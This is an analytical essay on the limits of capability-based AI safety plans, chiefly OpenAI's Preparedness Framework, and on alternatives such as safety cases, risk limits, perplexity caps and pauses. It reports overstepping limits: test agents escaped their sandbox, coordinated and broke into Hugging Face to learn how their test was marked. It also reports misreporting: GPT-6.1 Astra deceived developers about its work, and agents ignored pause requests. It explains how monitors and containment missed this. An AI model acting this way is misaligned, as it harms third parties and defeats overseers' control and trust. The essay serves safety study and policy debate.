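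One reason for pessimism is that a weaker model may behave well partly because it has few opportunities to behave badly. It may not see a way around a restriction, or be able to hide what it did. When a more capable model has those options, its developer is relying on a motive that was never properly tested. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had seen no harmful or spontaneous behaviour from the models it tested, according to Computer Weekly. Nine months later, it watched Astra deceive simulated software developers without being asked to. Both the tests and the models had changed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show how quickly a reassuring finding can go out of date.

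Correcting the failures that people notice can also make unnoticed failures a larger share of those that remain. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, of which tests can reveal 80. If training removes 95% of the visible flaws and half of the hidden ones, 4 visible and 10 hidden flaws remain. The model is much safer, but the developer sees a 95% improvement when the true figure is 86%, and most of the remaining flaws are hidden. If hidden flaws are more likely to be dangerous, the model's improving scores will overstate its safety even more.

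OpenAI has warned that the grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be enough for the next, more capable one, HeadTopics reports. The company also called rigorous safety cases an ambition, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

The move from Sol to Astra is one of the best-documented tests of whether success with one model carries over to the next. Astra behaved better than Sol in most situations that OpenAI tested, but it behaved worse in one that AISI designed and was harder to monitor. GPT-6.1 Astra then failed to stay within its limits reliably enough for release. These results support the developers' claim that they can find and reduce many failures, but they don't justify confidence that each new model will keep the improvement, even when the step between models is fairly small.

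Developers could produce better evidence by predicting how often a new model will fail in kinds of situations they have never used for training or testing, and then having outsiders test it. If those predictions were accurate across several large increases in capability, it would be reasonable to trust the method more. But all the evidence would come from models whose failures people could correct. The prediction for the first model whose failures people could not correct would go beyond anything they had tested, and the developer would have to decide whether to rely on it before finding out if it was right.

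## What do capability-based plans leave out?

A company can follow its plan fully and still miss a serious danger. The plan's rule for choosing which risks to cover may exclude the harm, the harm may start somewhere the plan barely covers, such as a training run or a test, or other developers may cause it. The company may also never have decided how much risk it will accept, so nobody can tell whether it has done enough. OpenAI's framework has gaps of each kind, though the company has closed some of them since 2025.

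### Harms that fail the selection rule

OpenAI attaches thresholds and safeguards to a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm | Harms that nobody has thought of |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Harms that nobody knows how to test for |
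| Severe | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Smaller harms |
| Net new | The same people could not have caused the same harm, at that scale and cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021 | Harms that AI makes no easier, cheaper or larger |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it | Slow harms that people could still correct |

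A risk has to meet all five criteria, so failing one excludes it, however bad the harm would be. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats from the categories with thresholds to its Research Categories. It explained that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and fissile material, and that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. The shortage of fissile material makes the harm less likely, but the secrecy only makes it harder to test for. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse help with such weapons. The framework also lists stronger safeguards, chosen in consultation with the American government, as a potential response, but it sets no threshold for when they would apply.

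OpenAI does not consider the risks from persuasion severe enough to include in its capability-based plan, and it says many of the problems need solutions across society. Outside that plan, it bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, investigates influence campaigns, and supports standards and state laws for recording where digital content comes from.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing. He accepts that society has to respond to persuasive AI but does not think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. He also quotes the "Critical" threshold from 2023, which described a model persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief contrary to their own interests. A model like that could presumably talk the staff of a laboratory or a power station into helping with an attack, which would meet the definition of severe harm. OpenAI's reason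 works better for the influence campaigns that people run today than for the model it once described. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole split safety experts, several of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

The definition of severe harm counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A rigged election would count only if it led to violence or economic damage, even though it might be very hard to undo. OpenAI's 2026 Governance Framework partly closes this gap by covering harmful manipulation. Under that framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not yet from manipulation.

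Slow harms fail on the last criterion. If AI cost workers hundreds of billions of dollars in wages over ten years, the damage would count as severe. But people would not feel it all at once, and governments could retrain or compensate those who lost work. Leaving out this kind of harm is partly reasonable, because no test of one model before release could predict how an economy will respond, and stopping one company's development would do little about it. The rule works less well for slow harms that become hard to reverse before anyone notices, such as a gradual loss of trust in evidence. These might count as irremediable, but someone would have to recognise that early, and OpenAI does not explain how it would do so.

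Capability-based plans can also miss large harms that build up from many small incidents, a weakness Karnofsky acknowledged when he defended if-then commitments. The Governance Framework's lower limit of more than 50 deaths does not solve this, because it applies to a single incident. If a model contributed to 100 incidents that each killed 40 people, 4,000 people would die without any incident reaching the limit.

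The first criterion's effect is the hardest to see, because the harms it leaves out are ones nobody has thought of. Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined twelve companies' plans in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) and found no process in any of them for discovering new kinds of danger. Amazon and G42 came closest, by noting that red teaming might reveal some. Although a company cannot set a threshold for an unknown harm, it can pay people to do open-ended searches for new ones.

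### Training, internal use and testing

Most of the checks in OpenAI's framework come before a release. The framework also covers important agents that only staff use. OpenAI assesses a version of a model still in development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk at that stage. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.

These rules do not clearly cover a research model that OpenAI runs only in training and tests. The company has to protect against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is "High" in cybersecurity, but the framework does not specify whether a large test counts as deployment. In July 2026, a large test did much more damage than most internal use does.

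OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to test how well several models could attack software. It ran the models without the safeguards it applies to its products, to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model that the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it too. Each agent, a copy of a model with its own task, was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

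METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also misused an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and an account at another company that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

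The agents were trying to pass the test. It included 198 tasks that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was marked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that the marking system would also check how they had found them. OpenAI had not included that check, so nothing the agents learned from the attack could have raised their scores.

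Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task and joined in anyway. Others left the message board because they judged the activity unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI. It had to rely on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates METR could study and could remove confidential information. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions while drafting and editing the report, though it stands by its conclusions. Its investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

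### When the measurement does the harm

A capability test should tell a company which safeguards it needs. In July the test itself caused harm, and it was dangerous under the same conditions that made it informative. OpenAI had turned off the usual protections, given the agents problems at the limit of their ability, and let some of them reason for far longer than customers can let them. Agents with more time to reason were more likely to use the message board. When OpenAI later added the instructions and software from its products, the models' tendency to attack outside their task fell by more than a hundredfold in early experiments. The tested models were therefore much more dangerous than the versions available to customers.

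If a plan uses test results to set safeguards, the first test of a new model takes place before anyone knows how much protection the model needs. To be safe, the company would have to protect the test as if the model had already crossed the capability threshold, which costs more but does not require knowing the result in advance.

The number of agents in a test matters too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting an attack. The chance of at least one attack is about 0.3% in a test with 30 agents and about 95% in a test with 30,000. Small trials would therefore give little warning of what might happen in the full test.

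OpenAI admitted that it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all internal tests. It already monitored many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". According to the technical report, this was because the company had concentrated on coding and paid less attention to research.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay probably overstates how well the system would have worked in July, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors. A better test came in September,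 when a model in training reached the internet through a network fault. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. That was fast enough to investigate during the run, but too late to keep the model off the internet.

More monitoring might not have been enough in July, because people had already seen some of the warning signs:

- In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission.
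- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a shared service. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, but the people leading the response did not realise how significant the communication between agents was.

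OpenAI noticed suspicious activity again on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The Preparedness Framework explains who approves a release, but not which warning signs should stop a test. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI has closed much of the monitoring gap in practice. After the break-in, it extended its monitoring to training runs and tests, and in November it wrote that it now also monitors every internal use with tools. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of its containment. A model must also pass one safety review before staff can use it for practical work and another before release. But these are current practices outside the Preparedness Framework.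 OpenAI also writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions at each stage, whereas the framework requires the group to assess the safeguards before OpenAI releases a "High" model.

California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". If these allegations are even partly right, a plan built around releases missed a large share of what was going wrong.

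### What one company cannot control

A company's safeguards protect people only from its own models. If another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy without those safeguards. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities of the July agents. Its technical report describes deliberate attacks by groups of agents as a credible near-term threat.

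A threshold is then useful mainly as advance notice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an open-weight model crosses a threshold eight months after a company's own model does, and that hospitals need twelve months to replace their vulnerable software. Even if the company's safeguards work perfectly, the hospitals are exposed for four months. Warning the hospitals earlier or helping them repair their systems would shorten that period, but better refusals would not.

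OpenAI's framework has one line on helping society prepare in each of two categories. The company promises to contribute to better policies and tools for defence when a model is "High" in cybersecurity, and to better public policy and pandemic preparedness when a model is "Critical" in biology. The framework gives no amounts, dates or tests of success, so almost any contribution would satisfy these promises. It also doesn't specify what hospitals, software makers or public health agencies should have ready by the time other developers catch up. OpenAI's access scheme for verified defenders helps with part of this, but it came after the framework and covers only cybersecurity.

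The developers most likely to spread these abilities may have no plan. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that had promised to publish a plan but had not done so, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, while DeepSeek and Alibaba never made the promise. All four have published model weights. Most companies with plans pay little attention to changes outside their own models, such as attackers becoming more skilled or finding cheaper ways to draw out a model's abilities. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less for monitoring such changes, and Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%.

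Groups of agents create a different problem, because thresholds mostly describe what one model can do. METR found that the agents in July reached milestones they could not have reached separately. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Testing the agents alone would have missed this. But a group's capability is not simply the sum of its members' capabilities, and these agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

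Working in a group can change how agents behave as well as what they can do. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Testing the hesitant agent on its own might have given a reassuring result. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and Astra followed none of them in the company's message-board test. But that test covers only one developer's agents. If agents from several companies meet on the open internet, each developer can monitor only its own agents' reasoning.

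### How much risk is acceptable?

OpenAI's framework defines how bad an outcome must be to count as severe harm, but it doesn't set a probability of that outcome at which the company must stop. Suppose a model might cause an attack that kills 5,000 people. If the chance is 1% a year, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year, and if the chance is 0.01%, it is one death every two years. OpenAI could claim to have "sufficiently minimized" the risk in either case.

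Even if each company limited its own risk, that would not determine how much total risk everyone else should bear, and no company's plan addresses that total. If twelve companies each accepted a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 11%.

Stelling and colleagues measured how common such gaps are. Most of them work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They based 65 criteria, in four equally weighted areas, on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers first scored each plan on every criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and two others checked the results for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

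The companies' total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new research.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best of every plan | A widespread weakness |
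|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | No process for finding unknown dangers |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | No limit that combines severity and probability |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | Little assurance against loss of control (median 6%) |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% | No role for internal auditors in seven plans |

The highest score for risk analysis was lower than the highest score in any other category, which suggests that no company has found a good method yet. No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, or explained how it had decided what was acceptable. xAI came closer than most by setting a threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it had no equivalent for loss of control. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment because its misalignment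 thresholds were still exploratory. No plan contained a measurable requirement for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

There are good reasons not to read these scores as measures of safety. Stelling and colleagues graded what the companies had written, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one with a long document. Companies can also break their written promises. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the public summary of a model's tests, despite having committed to share its test results. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether a commitment existed, not whether it was any good, so a company could score well with a threshold far too high to catch anything.

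The scores also depend on judgement. SaferAI helped to write G42's plan, which came third, a connection disclosed in the study. The order of the top two depends on the weights, and OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 32.2% to 31.6% if risk analysis counted double. AI Lab Watch, which grades a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while this study put Meta slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a young industry may not yet be able to meet a standard set by industries with decades of accident records.

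These objections count against the rankings more than against the main findings. If a plan sets no limit on risk, changing the weights would not add one, and anyone can check whether a plan sets a limit by reading it.

Later revisions have partly closed this gap. Under its Governance Framework, OpenAI now estimates the probability as well as the severity of three kinds of risk, and it applies safety margins when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It still does not publish the probability it would accept.

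### What if no safeguard is good enough?

Most plans are also vague about what the company would do if its safeguards fell short. Stelling and colleagues gave only OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI 50% or more for a commitment to stop. xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. Anthropic earned its score with a promise to pause training, which it dropped in February 2026, after the study.

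OpenAI's promise to halt does not cover what happens if nobody finds an adequate safeguard. The framework does not specify how long a halt could last, what should happen to the weights of a model already trained, or whether OpenAI would withdraw a model already in use. OpenAI has since argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, but this requirement still needs a rule for what happens when the documentation is not convincing.

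After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to make some of these decisions without a rule to follow. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it, and isolated saved versions in restricted storage. This was a strong response, but the model had no customers. Doing the same to a product that earns much of the company's revenue would be far harder, and the Preparedness Framework does not require it.

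## What could a plan rest on besides capability tests?

Once a company can no longer argue that a model is safe because it is incapable of serious harm, the company needs another reason to think it can proceed safely. Companies, legislators and critics have proposed several, and most still require capability tests for some narrower purpose.

| Proposal | What has to happen first | Where it still needs capability tests |
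|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The company shows that a particular use is acceptably safe | To check whether the model can beat its containment and monitors |
| Numerical risk limit | Estimated risk falls below a fixed figure | To estimate how often an attempt at harm would succeed |
| Capability cap | Developers show that they can monitor more capable models | To tell when a model has reached the cap |
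| Waiting period | Time passes before a new model helps to build its successor | To decide which models have to wait |
| Halt | Governments agree that development can safely resume | Nowhere, if the limit applies to computing power |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders check the company's evidence from inside | To judge the company's own tests |
| Social readiness | Likely victims put defences in place | To warn them, though often too late |

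### Arguing that a capable model is safe

Clymer and colleagues describe three ways to argue that a model capable of severe harm is safe. In a control argument, containment and monitoring would stop the model if it tried to cause harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the model would not try even if it had a good chance of succeeding. In a deference argument, the company relies on an AI adviser's judgement that the system is safe. The company still has to make a trustworthiness argument, but for the adviser.

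A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can support or refute. Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new coding agent for three months. It claims that the agent is acceptably unlikely to damage anyone else's systems in that time.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows the main ways this could happen | Past incidents and open-ended searches by outsiders | Nobody thought of the route the agent takes |
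| The agent rarely tries | Replays of real tasks and records from training | The agent recognised the tests |
| Barriers stop most attempts | Strong models try to break out and fail | Those models missed a weakness or held back |
| A monitor stops most of the rest | Staged attacks and measured response times | Real attempts look different from staged ones |
| Staff will halt the agent if the evidence changes | Drills, and a named person with the power to stop it | That person is under pressure to continue |

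The sub-claims about barriers and monitors depend on capability tests, because they concern what the agent can do against particular defences.

A case also has to explain how the sub-claims combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agents do a million tasks and try something harmful once in every 100,000 on average, or about ten times in total. If the barriers stop 90% of these attempts and the monitor stops 95% of the rest, the chance of at least one harmful incident is about 5%. But the attempts that get past the barriers are probably the cleverest, and the monitor may do worse on those. If it stops only half of them, the chance rises to about 39%.

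Anthropic published an argument of this kind in October 2025, in a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work or other important work. Anthropic focused on Claude Opus 4 and judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. Anthropic did not think these two points were enough, so it also examined the most likely routes to sabotage one by one. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning.

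That review shows the value of the format, because METR could point to weak steps in the argument, which a list of test scores would not allow. But one of Anthropic's two main supports was still the claim that its model lacked certain abilities. The same argument would be much weaker for Astra, which has independently carried out long simulated attacks.

### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that companies should produce structured safety documentation before continuing frontier reinforcement learning, and published guidelines for what the documentation should cover. The guidelines apply only to that stage of training and do not cover internal or public use, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

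The first group of measures is meant to stop training from rewarding bad behaviour. OpenAI recommends that people and AI agents clean up the training tasks, and that graders penalise a model for exploiting flaws in them. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, since a model marked on its reasoning may learn to hide it. Developers should also track how often a model recognises tests, and block the run if that rate reaches a set level.

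OpenAI recommends testing containment by using checkpoints from the training run to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach. It also recommends a live monitoring system that alerts a person on call and can pause a run before harm occurs. Developers should store transcripts where no person or agent can alter them.

Several senior people would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. They include the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as generating data or grading another model, so they can undo its influence.

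On paper, the vetoes are stronger than anything in the Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group only advises. But everyone who holds one works for the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff. He would count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if it was prevented. He thinks fully implementing the guidelines would be a big improvement, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

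In November, OpenAI extended the idea to later stages. Before staff use and again before release, it reviews whether the combined protections suit the model's capabilities and the access the model will have. The same model can therefore need different protections at different stages, which a single capability threshold does not capture.

OpenAI also built a stop control, called the Control Room, that doesn't depend on each research project having its own off switch. IT之家 reports that the control can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. That addresses the delay after somebody decides to stop, but in the July break-in the longer delay came before that decision.

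OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best sign so far that such reviews can change an outcome. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking users for permission. OpenAI still hopes to train future models from the same base model, so the review stopped the product's release but didn't remove the underlying ability.

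### What safety engineers would ask

Other industries developed safety cases for systems whose limits engineers could describe. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance research community, explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. They then specify the conditions in which it will operate, and usually consider harm from its intended use but not from deliberate attacks. The work lasts from development until the system is retired.

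Long argues that applying these steps to a highly capable AI raises unsolved scientific questions. He connects them to agent foundations, the study of what agents are and how they pursue goals. The July break-in shows the practical difficulty. OpenAI had drawn its boundary around isolated agents, which then formed a group and got into another company's servers. Before the test, it would have been hard to say which operating conditions a safety case should cover.

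This criticism is more serious than a complaint that AI companies fill in the forms badly, because a well-run company could follow the engineers' procedure and still lack the theory to judge whether its evidence applies outside the tests.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to using safety cases to control the pace of the whole industry. In the version he criticises, outside auditors can stop a company from developing further until it answers their concerns about deploying a model. He thinks this acts too late, because a company may make discoveries that thieves can steal and use even if it never deploys a dangerous model, and because waiting until the last moment to stop development requires complete trust that the stop will work.

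Westover also doubts that anyone could make a compelling case for a dangerous model today, even in theory. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let work continue. Companies could then carry on as before, but with the auditors' approval.

OpenAI's September guidelines partly address the objection about timing, because they apply before training continues. The other objection is harder to answer. A requirement for safety cases would nearly halt development if auditors refused every weak case, and would protect little if they accepted weak ones. The requirement still seems worth having because writing a safety case forces a company to state its assumptions, but a completed document doesn't prove that those assumptions hold.

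### A number for acceptable risk

We can't judge whether the coding agent's 5% chance of an incident is too high until someone decides how much risk is acceptable. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours came from accident records. Serious accidents had occurred about once in a million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic faults and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each fault a limit of one in a billion hours.

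A company could work from an overall limit to a required safeguard in a similar way. Suppose that society accepts a one-in-100,000 annual chance of catastrophe by one route, such as a biological attack with a model's help. Two serious groups try each year, and each would have a 5% chance of success with full help from the model. If f is the chance that the safeguards fail against a given group, then:

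2 × 0.05 × f = 0.00001, so f = 0.0001

The safeguards may fail only once in 10,000 attempts. The company would need about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure to show this with 95% confidence, and real attackers might still do something the tests did not include.

All of these numbers are invented, and the 5% is the most troublesome because it depends on how much the model helps. Trials of the kind Hong and colleagues ran give wide ranges even for simple tasks. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%, the permitted failure rate runs from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. A company could choose the lenient end of that range and claim it had met the limit.

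Nuclear engineers once faced a milder version of this problem. Without a long record of accidents to draw on, a 1975 American government study estimated the chance of a reactor meltdown by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and human operators. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, though they considered the method useful. The following year, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important dangers, so it was more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the probability of a meltdown.

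AI developers have fewer parts with measured failure rates to start from. A misaligned model might also try to get around its safeguards, which a valve does not do. So publishing a range of risk estimates and the assumptions behind it would be useful now, but a numerical limit that a company can pass or fail would give false precision for most severe AI risks.

A plan could rest on a hazard scale, which would avoid putting a probability on catastrophe. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would be based on the categories used for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would publish it within six months and test it against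 real incidents.

This would take the choice of safeguards away from the company, but someone would still have to test a model to place it on the scale. The same is true of the law OpenAI wants. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory "capability-based" regulation.

### A limit on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman propose limiting how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each threshold before going further.

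The proposal would still limit a company that had solved alignment, because Altman and Brockman worry about losing control even of an aligned system. The Preparedness Framework, by contrast, lets a company continue at any level of capability once its safeguards are good enough.

To measure capability, they favour perplexity alongside other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had set out the reasons eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then test it on text kept out of the training data. If the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, the log-perplexity L is:

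L = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N

Perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>, and lower values mean better predictions. The third column of the table converts Pachocki's figures into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
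|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the last range but does not know what they will be. He also expects models to become harder to audit and better at recognising tests. He thinks AI could produce a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that safety research is unlikely to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

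Perplexity saturates more slowly than ordinary tests, and it does not require testers to guess which dangerous ability to look for. Sandbagging is probably harder too, because pretraining directly rewards good predictions. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who considers perplexity a much better guide than computing power because it also captures gains in efficiency.

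Pachocki admits four weaknesses in this measure. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. A score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest achievable score, since some text is unpredictable even in principle.

The most damaging omission is later training. thezvi points out that OpenAI's figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that time OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and work as agents. A cap set slightly above GPT-4 in 2023 would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

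The unknown lowest possible value makes it hard to decide how far apart to set the limits. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 could be a modest advance or a very large one, since it covers 15% of the remaining distance if the lowest value is 0.3 and 44% if it is 0.6.

Perplexity also can't provide the comparison with people that the proposal calls for. People are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly old language models, so beating the human score wouldn't show that a model has exceeded human understanding. Determining that would require other evaluations, and those are mostly capability tests.

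Outsiders would also have to trust the numbers. OpenAI measured them on its own private code, and Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that third parties can't verify them. Infocom adds that the proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Reuters found that Pachocki's essay also does not settle what the milestone is or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman called the cap a high-level idea and wrote that "the details will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

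So far OpenAI has published its scores, but no group of developers has agreed to a cap.

### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei published his proposals for legislation a few hours before Altman and Brockman's post. He lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and that the government could block a model it considered unsafe. Developers would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

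The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A fixed wait has more effect as research speeds up. If a generation takes six months of work, the wait extends it to eight or nine months. If AI cuts the work to one month, the wait extends it to three or four, slowing development by a factor of three or four. However fast research became, a company could complete at most about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. These figures assume the company does no useful work on the next model during the wait. It almost certainly would do some, so the real effect would be smaller.

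The rule is attractive because nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous before the wait begins. Whether the wait makes anyone safer depends on what the company does during it. When OpenAI held back its largest training run in August, it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

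A company that slows down alone may fall behind. According to Scientific American, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development, but said the leading laboratories would have to take part and be able to show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine and believed Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic's later six-week delay is some evidence against this, but it was a small sacrifice compared with those its proposals would require in a close race.

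Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. MIRI disagrees that developers can build it safely, and wants governments to stop the race between states as well as between companies. In 2025 its staff drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that advances towards superintelligence. Inspectors would verify compliance largely by tracking AI chips and their use.

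This version of a halt does not depend on capability tests, because inspectors count computing power. It would work even if a model could hide all its abilities. But a limit on computing power does not cover gains from better methods, so the draft also restricts research, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre. Two governments that distrust each other would also have to accept intrusive checks. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China set up in September 2026 falls far short of such checks.

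WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a proposal by American legislators that would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, including any system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities. Their ban would need capability tests to decide which systems it covers, whereas a limit on computing power would not. The word "match" would make the result especially contentious, because current models already exceed people at some tasks and do poorly at others. President Trump dismissed the industry's calls for regulation in September.

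### Evaluators inside the company

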